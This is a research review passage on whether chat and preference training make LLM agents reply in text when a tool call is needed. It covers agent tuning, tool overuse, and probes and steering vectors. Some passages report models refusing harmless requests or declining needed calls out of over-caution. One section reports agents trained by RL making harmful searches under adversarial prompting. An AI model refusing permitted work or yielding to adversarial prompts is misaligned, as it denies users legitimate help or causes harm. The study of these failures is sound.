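Meta trained the LLaMA-2 chat models with both supervised tuning and preference training. MINT includes no version from between the two stages, so its results can't separate their effects. Wang and colleagues suggest that preference training could hurt the use of tools over several turns, but caution that "it's hard to conclude that RLHF in general hurts model performance". In the summary, Wang suggests that preference training may do harm only when the preference data consist of single exchanges, as they did for LLaMA-2. Training a model to make each response as good as possible by itself does little to teach it that an incomplete first step can lead to a better result later.

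Wang and colleagues speculate that tuning improved the overall scores of Vicuna 7B and Lemur 70B because ShareGPT contains many multi-turn conversations. On household tasks, however, Lemur fell by 1.5 points and Vicuna 7B by 6.7. CodeLLaMA 7B also barely changed on these tasks, while CodeLLaMA 13B lost 6.0 points. The household losses range from two tasks to 62, so they seem to depend on the particular data and training recipe. Lemur is the clearest evidence that a model can keep almost all of its ability to act after chat fine-tuning.

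A second set of MINT results supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 play a helpful user who commented on each turn. With this help, Vicuna 7B solved 64.9% of the household tasks, compared with 46.3% for its base model. LLaMA-2 13B Chat solved only 9.7%, compared with 60.5% for its base model. If LLaMA-2 13B Chat could do the tasks and merely tended to stop, comments on every turn should have helped it much more.

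Later work supports the suspicion about single-turn data, at least for mathematics and code. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) built preference data that included multi-turn runs in which a model wrote code, received the result and tried again. The preferred action in each pair was the correct one, judged against known solutions. They trained supervised models further on these data and tested them on MINT's mathematics and programming problems. All three preference-training methods raised both of the 7B model's scores, and one raised its mathematics score from 28.4% to 43.6%. In the 70B model, the two methods that worked raised three of the four scores and lowered the other by 0.8 points.

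These results show that preference training can improve tool use over several turns. Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the data, because their supervised stage had used only single-turn examples from the same collection. They didn't test household tasks, where the LLaMA-2 chat models did worst. They also rewarded correctness, while ordinary chat preferences depend on which answer a person or model likes better, so the number of turns may not be the only difference that matters.

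### A model that spoke when it should have acted

*EmpathyAgent* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, describes something much closer to reply bias. It puts models in a simulated home with a person who needs emotional support. In one scenario, someone sits on the sofa sighing, and a good response is to bring them some water. The model reads a description of the scene and must produce a sequence of actions that the simulator can execute. The main score measures how much this sequence overlaps with a reference sequence.

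Before training on the benchmark, Llama3-8B scored 0.73%. It usually produced a short piece of dialogue and no actions. After supervised training on the benchmark's examples, its score rose to 55.87%, above GPT-4-turbo's 40.00%. A separate copy trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward model based on pairs of action sequences, reached 23.75%.

The training behind the versions labeled "IFT" (instruction fine-tuning) and "RLHF" taught the model which household actions to take. This was closer to agent tuning than to chat fine-tuning, so despite the labels, these versions aren't directly comparable to MINT's base and chat models. It is also unclear which model the training started from, because Meta released Llama 3 8B as both a base and a chat-tuned model, and the main text gives only the name "Llama3-8B". The talking may be a habit from chat tuning if the starting model was the chat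 model, but it had another cause if it was the base model.

The task also makes dialogue more likely than most agent work does, because kind words are a natural response to someone who is sad, even if the benchmark also requires giving them a glass of water. The experiment does show that training with preferences can move a model from talking toward acting when the preferred examples are actions. Reinforcement learning from preferences therefore doesn't inherently push models toward conversation.

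### Does chat training make models ask less?

A tendency to reply could show up as more questions, since a question to the user is also a text-only reply. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied questions as one way people make sure they understand each other. They took conversations from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion, and had models write the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's next message. GPT-4 then classified the messages. In emotional support, 27.9% of the human messages were follow-up questions and 3.1% were requests for clarification. GPT-3.5's messages were follow-up questions 10.8% of the time and never requests for clarification.

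To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues gave Mistral 7B supervised training on example conversations, then preference training, and tested it at ten points during each stage. They measured how well the model agreed with the human supporters on when to ask a question or give an acknowledgment. Supervised training had no detectable effect on this agreement. Agreement fell as preference training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for clarifications.

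The preference data somewhat favored avoiding questions, which appeared in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones. Raters who see only one exchange may reasonably prefer an answer over a question, because they never see the better answer the question might have led to.

The effect on how often the model asked is less clear. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages in the supervised version to 16.0% in the preference-trained version, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Clarifications rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, well within the margin of error, and acknowledgments rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. In a separate set of Llama 7B models, preference training reduced the average frequency of these three kinds of message by 7.0% or 12.1%, depending on the method. So preference training probably makes models worse at judging when to ask, and may make them ask fewer follow-up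 questions. The evidence doesn't show that it reduces requests for clarification, which were rare at every stage. It also doesn't show the effect of chat fine-tuning as a whole, because the published comparison starts with a model that has already had supervised training.

Asking fewer questions wouldn't necessarily make an agent act more. The models in this study had no tools, so their only alternative to a question was other text. If an agent asks less because it tends to answer straight away, r could stay the same while the wording of its text-only replies changes. But an agent that asks less because it relies on assumptions about what the user wants might make tool calls sooner, including some that it should have checked first.

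### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 comparison of base and chat-tuned agents that counts text-only replies separately, though it may have missed one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compares recent base and instruction-tuned models, but only on whether they name the right tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) measures how often small models answer in prose when they should call a tool, but it compares them before and after tool-use training, and its "base" models apparently had training beyond pretraining.

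A better comparison would count needless replies separately from malformed calls, and only at steps where both the base model and the chat model can make the right call when told to. It would also need to test each model with and without a chat template and a worked example, since either the template or the example could favor one model.

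## What training on tool use changes

Agent tuning is further training on sequences of tool calls and their results. It adds examples, missing from InstructGPT's training prompts, in which the right response to a message is an action. If chat training leaves a bias toward replying, agent tuning should weaken it. It can also overcorrect and produce models that call tools unnecessarily.

### Learning from recorded runs

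The simplest kind of agent tuning is imitation. Each training example, called a trajectory, records a task followed by every output from the agent and every result that came back. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, had GPT-4 attempt household, shopping, database and other tasks, and kept 1,866 trajectories, nearly all of them fully successful. The trajectories average about five turns, each with a written thought followed by an action. The researchers formatted them as chats, with feedback from the environment in the user's position. For example, a "user" message may report that a cupboard is empty, and the assistant then opens another.

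The model reads the whole trajectory but learns to produce only its own part. The training loss is

L = −Σ mₜ log P(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens),

where mₜ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for everything else. *Salesforce Koa* (2026), a report on a model for business software, describes the same kind of mask, which leaves only assistant and tool-call tokens in the loss. Tool results affect what the model learns to do next, but it doesn't learn to write them. A long run therefore gives the model many examples of continuing for each example of stopping.

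Developers also have to decide where a training example ends. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, treats an assistant message as intermediate only if it makes a tool call and a result follows immediately. Any other message ends the response, and the developers cut the example there. The training data therefore follows the same stopping rule as Codex. If the recorded runs stop only when the work is done, the model should learn to save text-only replies for the end, but if some stop at a plan or an offer of help, it can learn to stop there too.

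### Rewarding a finished task

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a program scores them. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give the central formula. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

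Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative advantage. If two of eight attempts finish the task and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the successes each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. An attempt that stops to ask "Shall I continue?" before doing the work is one of the failures, so training makes that question less probable.

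Preference training has no built-in penalty for needless replies. A rater who compares two messages may prefer a clear plan or a polite offer, whether or not anyone carries it out. Reinforcement learning on finished tasks should therefore reduce r, the probability of a needless reply, more reliably than preference training does. But it works only on tasks that the model sometimes completes. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the needless question is not penalized. GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same credit, as Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. When it penalizes an attempt for a needless question, it therefore makes the sensible tool calls before the question less probable too.

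### Mixing agent runs with conversation

The *AgentTuning* experiments started from the chat versions of Llama 2, so they can't show what agent tuning would do to a base model. The researchers mixed their agent runs with ShareGPT conversations, varied the share of agent data from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps, and chose 20% because it did best on unfamiliar tasks. They also trained models on each kind of data alone. In the table, "practiced" tasks belong to the six kinds in the agent data, and "new" tasks belong to six other kinds. The researchers scaled the scores so that the models they evaluated average 1.

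| Data added to Llama 2 chat | 7B, practiced | 7B, new | 70B, practiced | 70B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Agent runs only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 2.47 | 0.87 |
| Both | 1.96 | 0.67 | 2.55 | 1.40 |

Training on agent runs greatly improved performance on the practiced tasks. On ALFWorld, the household simulation where MINT's LLaMA-2 chat models did badly, the 7B model went from 2% to 84%, above GPT-4's 78%. But the 7B model trained only on agent runs failed almost completely on new tasks, doing worse than before agent tuning.

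Training on more conversation, with no agent runs, raised the scores on both kinds of task. This is evidence against a simple theory of reply bias, which predicts that more conversation means less action. The theory could still be right, since the conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and may have taught Llama 2 to reason better, which could outweigh a stronger habit of replying. One of the new tasks, HotpotQA, is also question answering, where writing good answers helps. But the result shows that training on conversation doesn't always make a model a worse agent.

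One failed run looks like reply bias. When a function call produced an error in a task about a knowledge graph, Llama 2 70B chat told the user to implement the function, while the agent-tuned version made the correct call. But in a household task, the same chat model kept acting, repeating one action until it failed. Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the chat models' failures on the practiced tasks to elementary errors such as invalid actions and repetition. They don't report needless replies separately, so we can't tell from the improvement how much r fell.

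### Agent data rewritten as dialogue

*Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that agent data work better when they look more like a chat, which suggests that the alternation of user and assistant turns is not itself the problem. Earlier agent data put a labeled thought, an action and its arguments into one structured output. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on such data, it quickly learned the fixed format but still predicted the content poorly. They rewrote the data as ordinary dialogue, adding turns that elicit the parts of a call one at a time. As before, they computed the loss only on the assistant's text.

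Rewriting the data as dialogue raised the 7B model's score from 61.8 to 64.9 on T-Eval, a step-by-step test of tool use, and from 25.4 to 27.9 on HotpotQA. More training data could explain these gains, because the dialogue version contained 37.3 million training tokens and the original 19.2 million. But the model still scored 66.3 and 28.5 after the researchers cut the dialogue data to 18.1 million tokens by giving more weight to reasoning and less to the skills that the model learned quickly. Extra tokens can't explain that result, though the weighting may account for some of it.

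A model can therefore act through the chat format. In the rewritten data, naming a tool is a reply to the previous message, so a habit of replying could even help the model call the tool. Whether training favors action depends on which replies the data contain. However, neither test shows whether the model would keep going through a long task, since T-Eval scores individual steps and the HotpotQA runs are short.

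### One model for dialogue and function calling

An agent that books hotels needs to hold a conversation and call tools. Acikgoz, Greer and colleagues (2025) compared models built for one of these jobs with CoALM, which they trained for both, in *Can a Single Model Master Both Multi-turn Conversations and Tool Use?* They tuned Llama models on 311,583 examples of tracking a user's requests, calling functions, and doing both within one conversation. MultiWOZ tests whether a model completes bookings and similar requests through dialogue, while API-Bank and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) test tool calls.

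| Model | Built for | MultiWOZ success | API-Bank, level 1 | BFCL overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoALM 8B | Both | 51.6 | 92.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | General use | 19.9 | 72.7 | 49.8 |
| Hammer 2.0 7B | Function calling | 23.5 | 90.1 | 52.1 |
| ToolAce | Function calling | 18.0 | 81.5 | 52.6 |
| FNCTOD | Dialogue | 44.4 | 3.9 | Not given |
| NC-Latent-TOD | Dialogue | 68.3 | 3.2 | Not given |

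CoALM 8B did slightly better than the function-calling specialists at function calling and much better at dialogue, but it didn't beat every dialogue specialist. The 70B version scored 69.4 on MultiWOZ task completion, compared with 75.5 for GPT-4o. The paper's claim that its larger models outperform GPT-4o on dialogue therefore holds for tracking what the user wants but not for completing the task.

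The dialogue specialists' very low API-Bank scores are weak evidence that training for conversation destroys tool use. API-Bank measures how closely the output text matches a reference call, so a model that has learned another format will fail even when it attempts the right call.

The more useful comparisons leave out part of CoALM's training data. Without the function-calling examples, the 8B model scored 35.4 on BFCL, well below the 49.8 of the Llama model it started from. Dialogue training might have caused the drop, but narrow training in one format could explain it just as well, because the remaining data included 82,236 examples from booking conversations with tool calls, all in one style of reasoning and acting. Leaving out only those mixed examples raised the BFCL score from 53.7 to 56.6 and lowered MultiWOZ success by 1.6 points, so any tradeoff between conversation and tool use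 was small here.

CoALM 8B's improvement on BFCL also came partly from better recognition of when not to act. Its accuracy at recognizing that none of the available tools was relevant rose from 47.9% to 83.0%, while its accuracy on multi-turn tool use fell from 10.25% to 7.00%. For the 70B model, multi-turn accuracy rose from 7.25% to 26.25%.

### Choosing among calling, asking and declining

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) directly tests the decision between calling a tool and replying. Every question in the benchmark needs a tool. In 1,295 cases, the right tool is available and the user has given enough information to call it. In 1,062 cases, the user has left out a required detail, so the model should ask for it. In another 1,295, no available tool can answer the question, and the model should say so. Each question comes with four prepared responses, one of which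 is a direct answer and always wrong. The response to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its choice.

The researchers made three versions of an 8B model from Mistral-NeMo-Minitron Base. They gave the first supervised training on existing tool-calling data and general data. For the second, they added examples of asking and declining to that data. They trained the third in the same way as the first, then gave it preference training on pairs of right and wrong choices.

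| Error | Existing tool data | With added examples | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a tool instead of asking | 738 | 284 | 259 |
| Called a tool instead of declining | 537 | 282 | 106 |
| Asked instead of calling | 20 | 132 | 148 |
| Declined instead of calling | 7 | 9 | 138 |
| Answered directly instead of calling | 7 | 11 | 17 |

Needless calls fell from 54% to 24% and 15% of the cases that didn't warrant a call. The last three rows are text-only replies where a useful call was available, so they give an estimate of r. That estimate rose from 2.6% to 11.7% with the added examples and to 23.4% with preference training. In this experiment, teaching a model when not to act made it more likely to reply when it should have acted. The added examples mostly produced unnecessary questions, while preference training also produced many unnecessary refusals.

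The 23.4% is probably higher than the rate in normal use. When the models wrote their own responses and GPT-4 Turbo classified them, the preference-trained version did considerably better than the multiple-choice test suggested. It scored 62.5% on BFCL questions that call for a tool, about the same as the first version's 62.2%. The version with added examples scored only 57.5%, so it was somewhat over-cautious.

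Models that other developers had already tuned varied widely, and the label "chat" or "agent" is a poor guide to r. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a chat-tuned model, had almost no reply bias at the first step of a task. It failed to choose a needed call only five times in about 1,290, and it chose a call in 87% of the cases that didn't need one. xLAM 7B, built for function calling, chose text in 42% of the cases that required a call.

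Ross and colleagues also observe that over-caution gets worse if a "helpfulness training step" follows supervised training, which is close to a direct claim that ordinary preference training raises r. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### What else changed in these comparisons

None of these experiments varied the amount of conversation and held everything else constant.

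| Study | What the researchers compared | What changed besides the amount of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentTuning* | Conversations, agent runs, or both | Subject matter, and the model that wrote the examples (mostly GPT-3.5 for conversations, mostly GPT-4 for agent runs) |
| *Agent-FLAN* | Structured output or dialogue | Number of tokens and turns, and in the final version the weight of each skill |
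| Acikgoz and colleagues | Training with or without one source of data | Output format and size of the training set, which shrank by 69% without function calling |
| Ross and colleagues | Training with or without examples of asking and declining | Training method, and how closely the test's wording matched the training data |

A cleaner experiment would give a base model and its chat version identical agent tuning. If chat training leaves a lasting bias toward replying, the chat version should still have a higher r afterward. If the two end up with the same r, either agent tuning removed the bias or chat training never created one.

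### Calls that add nothing

Tool overuse is the opposite error, in which a model calls a tool when doing so doesn't help. *Agent-FLAN* includes an early test for this that looks for signs of tool use in responses that should be plain text. FireAct, an earlier agent-tuned model, scored 40.4, compared with 78.7 for Llama 2 7B (higher is better). Agent tuning didn't always lower the score, since a model tuned with the *AgentTuning* method slightly outscored Llama 2. *Agent-FLAN* then added training examples of ordinary conversation with tools available and of requests for tools that weren't available. Its model's score rose from 84.5 to 89.1, with a loss of only 0.3 points on T-Eval. The test counts phrases such as "I need to call" as well as real calls, so it partly measures talk about acting.

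Reinforcement learning can cause overuse because most rewards depend only on the final answer. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* puts the decision as an inequality. An agent that maximizes its reward should call a tool if

P(correct | tool) − P(correct | no tool) > (λ / R) × extra cost,

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight on cost. If the reward ignores cost, λ is zero, and even a tiny improvement in the odds justifies a call. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. During reinforcement learning, the 7B model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem.

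Training then continued with a penalty of 0.05 for each tool call in a correct solution. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that is 90% sure without a tool now gains from a call only if it raises the chance of a right answer above about 92.3%. Tool use fell to 2.8 rounds. Accuracy barely changed on two of three test sets, but it dropped from 40.0% to 35.8% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Some of the calls removed by the penalty may therefore have been useful.

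In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), Chen, Tang and colleagues penalize redundant tool calls mainly on easier questions and include some attempts without tools in each training group. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their method cut calls by 18% to 25% across three models and improved average performance. Reinforcement learning isn't the only source of tool overuse, since *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports it as the default in models given only a prompt.

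Agents can also learn to act on irrelevant cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In one version, every factual question began with a tag resembling a web-index label. When the researchers put that tag on grade-school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Reinforcement learning without such cues added little needless searching, never more than 4% on the mathematics tests. Penalizing each call that another model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the effect.

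The agent formed this habit only for search, which it had learned to use well, and not for Python, where its accuracy hardly improved. A similar process could lead an agent to respond with prose when it sees the marker that ends a user's message, but the experiment tested only mistaken tool calls.

An agent that tends to overuse tools could still have reply bias, because r covers only the steps where a tool call would help, and overuse happens on the others. The agent might run Python to add two small numbers and then stop a long coding job halfway to ask whether it should continue.

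### Old habits after reinforcement learning

Yang, Padarha and colleagues examined how reinforcement learning for search affects another habit learned in instruction tuning, refusing harmful requests. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on harmless questions, rewarding correct final answers in the required format. Afterward, the models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and often turned them into safer searches. But under adversarial prompting, they made harmful searches much more readily than the original models and continued through several steps. They scored as much as 69.6% lower on search safety than the originals. Adding a penalty during training restored the earlier level of safety without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

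A habit from instruction tuning can persist through later training on tool use, at least on the surface. One likely reason is that the training objective penalizes moving away from a reference model, which discourages changes that don't earn reward. The habit of replying needlessly should be less durable than the habit of refusing harmful requests. Training on harmless questions doesn't penalize refusing harmful ones, but a needless reply in the middle of a search often prevents the model from earning the reward for a correct answer. Needless replies would be most likely to persist in situations the training tasks left out, such as a long job with a natural pause between stages.

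### Results stage by stage

Some developers now publish results for each stage of training, which could help separate the effects of training on conversation from those of training on tool use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports results for two open models across supervised training, reinforcement learning, preference training and alignment with a written charter. In the 70B model, reinforcement learning cut the average response on three chat benchmarks from 367 to 253 tokens, and preference training then reversed the cut, raising the average to 495. The alignment stages also made both models refuse many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Longer chat answers don't imply that an agent will reply needlessly during a task, but refusing a harmless request that it had the tools to carry out would be a needless reply.

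The effect of agent tuning also depends on what the model could already do. *Salesforce Koa* tried supervised training on synthetic tool-use examples with a model that had already been through post-training. The model's multi-turn BFCL score fell from 54.1% to 53.2%, and the developers turned to reinforcement learning instead. In *LiteSearch-VL* (2026), training on full trajectories raised the average success rate of a much smaller search agent, with 2 billion parameters, from 0.1% to 28.4%. This gain had nothing to do with reply bias. In the published example, the model ran the same two searches before and after training, but training had taught it to reply with an answer in the required format.

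*Rufus-Air* offers the most promising training sequence for a direct test. It trains the model on general agent tasks, coding and search before applying reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve open-ended responses. The summary reports how each stage changed scores on the benchmarks it targeted, so it can miss a side effect of the last stage on tool use. Measuring r immediately before and after that stage, with the same tools and harness, would nearly isolate the effect of preference training on a model that already knows how to act.

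## Measurements inside the model of the choice between a call and a reply

Counting an agent's replies before and after a training stage would show whether r, the probability of a needless reply, had changed, but not what had changed inside the model. When an agent replies needlessly, its internal activity may contain no sign that it needs a tool, or a sign that has no effect on the output. In 2026, several research groups examined the point where a model either calls a tool or replies. They could predict the choice before the model wrote anything and could often reverse it, but they found no general bias toward replying.

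### Reading the choice and changing it

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token it holds a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. The activation at the last token of the prompt determines which token the model is likely to write first. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a tool call opens with a special token that ordinary prose doesn't contain. If the model responds without reasoning first, its first token therefore usually shows whether it will call a tool, but Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* that some calls begin partway through a response.

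A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict something, such as whether the model is about to call a tool. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes. They can also push the model toward one choice by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to an activation.

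Neurons can predict a model's choice without determining it. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, trained probes to predict when six instruction-tuned models would miss a needed tool call or make a needless one. The probes scored between 0.90 and 1.00 before the model had written anything, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Yet changing the neurons the probes relied on had no more effect than changing control neurons.

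### One verb that switches between calling and replying

The most detailed account of the mechanism comes from Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They built 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb. In one pair, the model has a tool for writing files and the user asks it to "Save" or to "Explore" the body of a function. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model called the tool after the first kind of verb (an execution verb) and replied in words after the second (an analysis verb).
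2. They copied activations from the execution run into the analysis run, one layer and one position at a time. In early layers, the activation at the verb carried the effect. By layer 24 of 36, the activation at the last token of the prompt did, and copying it produced a call on every test prompt.
3. They subtracted the analysis activation from the execution activation at that point and averaged the result over 300 pairs: μ = mean(h_execution − h_analysis). They call μ the tool-call vector.
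4. They added μ to the activation on analysis prompts and subtracted it on execution prompts, using the 200 pairs they had held back.

Adding the vector raised the share of analysis prompts that produced a call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the share for execution prompts from 100% to 0%. In a separate control, adding a random vector of the same length produced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, and subtracting one stopped only 2.3% of calls on execution prompts. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction as well as its size. The starting rates of 0% and 100% come from how the researchers selected the pairs, so they don't show how often the model obeys a request to write or save something.

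The vector also worked on requests unlike the ones used to build it. After the researchers adjusted its length for each new kind of task, it fully controlled the choice in tests with web search, database queries and email. Subtracting it also stopped 93.1% of the calls for 160 requests phrased as questions or statements rather than commands, such as "I haven't gotten to" some task yet.

The test closest to real agent work used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Gong and colleagues intervened partway through telecom support runs, where the model had 16 to 43 tools and a history of at least 5,000 tokens. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. Random vectors suppressed 1.5% of calls and turned no replies into calls. The vector therefore still affects the choice in the middle of a run, but the model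 still made most calls when it was subtracted, so a long history probably supports calling in other ways too. The 70.0% can't be read as a rate of corrected mistakes, because a support agent often has to answer the customer and the researchers didn't judge whether each reply should have been a call.

They repeated the experiment on six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, building a separate vector for each. In the customer-service runs, subtracting the vector suppressed between 61.3% and 97.0% of these models' calls. The effect of adding it varied much more, turning 7.5% of text replies into calls in Qwen3.5-4B and 92.0% in Mistral Small 3.2.

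### A default toward calling

Gong and colleagues found that, on coding tasks, Qwen3-8B tended to make a call unless the user asked for analysis. With a neutral verb such as "Consider," "Handle" or "Process," the average probability of a call was 0.85. An analysis verb such as "discuss" cut it to 0.004. If chat training had left the model with a general bias toward replying, we might instead expect it to reply unless the user clearly asked for an action.

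This default comes from the text that the harness puts around the request, which the researchers call the scaffold. It consists of role instructions, a description of the tool, and a template showing how to write a call. The table gives the probability of a call when the researchers left out some of these parts.

| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.85 | 0.004 |
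| Role instructions and template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and tool description | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |

With only the template, the model almost always opened a call, even when the user wanted a discussion and the prompt described no tool. The tool description made its choice depend much more on what the user had asked for. Without the template, the model almost never opened a call. This last result is hard to interpret because the template also specifies the special token, so without it the model might attempt a call in another format, which this measure would miss.

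The default also depends on whether the message contains a task. With the full scaffold in place, there were no calls after an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question. A coding task with no verb produced calls 32.3% of the time.

Gong and colleagues then used transcoders to study how an analysis verb overrides the default. Transcoders approximate what part of a layer computes as a sum of many separate features, each active on particular kinds of text. In the layers where the vector forms, features more active after analysis verbs contributed about twice as much to it as those more active after execution verbs. Most of the strongest ones pushed the activation away from calling. One was most active on prompts with "Discuss" and "Explore," and its output pointed toward words such as "none" and "nothing." Switching off five of these suppressing features raised the call rate on analysis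 prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off random suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. In all seven models, the features more active on analysis prompts contributed more than the others, although only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B. On this account, analysis verbs suppress a default that execution verbs mostly leave unchanged.

This suppression isn't reply bias as r defines it, because a reply is the right response when a user asks to discuss a function and the only tool writes files. Another experiment suggests that the suppression depends on whether the tool fits the request. "Review" led to a call in 4% of cases with the file-writing tool and in 100% with a tool for submitting reviews. A fixed association between "Review" and replying would have kept the second figure low. The default can also cause the opposite error, since "Write" triggered the review tool in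 34% of cases.

Other models have different defaults. Chen and colleagues gave five instruction-tuned models the same mix of factual, arithmetic and text-manipulation questions, with a prompt that allowed tools but didn't require them. The call rate ranged from 7% in Qwen3-4B to 83% in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On questions about obscure people and places, Qwen3-4B almost never searched, although it answered only 29% correctly. A steering vector raised its accuracy to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. Searching would therefore have helped on at least 27% of these questions, so Qwen3-4B has a high r, even though it is from the same family as the model with a default toward calling.

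### Defining tool need by the model's own failures

Whether a call is useful depends partly on what the model can do without it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore had each model attempt every question ten times without tools. If the model failed at least once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. The tool was a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability.

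The choice between calling a tool and replying did not match whether a tool was needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of all questions. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of questions needing a tool that got a reply instead.

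| Task and model | Missed calls | Needless calls | Replied when a tool was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 24% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 70% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 74% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 75% |
| Factual, Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 13.2% | 68% |
| Factual, Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 60% |
| Factual, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 14.9% | 57% |
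| Factual, Llama-3.2-3B | 20.1% | 12.7% | 74% |

On arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B's errors were mostly missed calls, while Qwen3-8B's were mostly needless ones. The two Qwen models also swapped tendencies between the tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that "no single, uniform bias can fully explain these mismatch errors." A tendency to reply can't explain why Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 45% of the problems it could reliably solve alone.

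The last column supports that conclusion less. In seven of the eight rows, the model replied on more than half of the questions for which it needed a tool. Needless calls look common partly because most questions didn't need a tool, so there were many more chances to make that error. A high r was therefore typical of these small models, even though some also called too much.

These figures probably overstate r. The definition counts a model that succeeds nine times out of ten as needing the tool, even though its single reply may well be correct. It also doesn't check that the tool would help. A calculator helps with long multiplication, but TruthfulQA is full of common misconceptions, which a web search may repeat. The arithmetic rows are therefore better evidence. Even in those rows, answering wrongly from memory is different from stopping a job halfway to offer help, and the same model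 might do one often and the other rarely.

### The knowing-doing gap

Cheng and colleagues next asked whether the errors arise because the model's activations don't reflect the need for a tool, or because that information doesn't reach the output. They trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. The need probe worked fairly well on arithmetic and less well on the factual questions, while the call probe worked well on both.

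They then traced individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most of the mismatches, the probe had correctly read the need for a tool from the activation at the last token, but the model's action did not match. They call this the knowing-doing gap. Where the activation directly drives the next token, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, so a stronger signal of need did little to make a call more likely. The directions were also nearly perpendicular in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

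Forcing or blocking the call token according to the need probe reduced mismatches on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The reductions on factual questions were smaller.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, report a version of the gap that looks more like reply bias. In small Qwen2.5 chat models, a probe almost perfectly separated requests that needed a tool from those that didn't, yet the models failed to make a call in over 80% of the cases that needed one. They call this the "Lazy Agent" failure. But they counted a call only if a strict parser accepted it, so these failures may include malformed calls, which are attempts to act.

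Saying that the models "know" when they need a tool overstates what the probes measure. The need probe was trained on the right answers, and it may have learned to recognize features of the question, such as the length of an arithmetic expression, since longer ones are harder. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is visible in the problems themselves, and they describe the evidence from this probe as correlational. When they asked the models whether a tool was necessary, the answers were poor, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every factual question. The activations contain information that could improve the choice between a call and a reply, but the models may never have learned to use it to make that choice.

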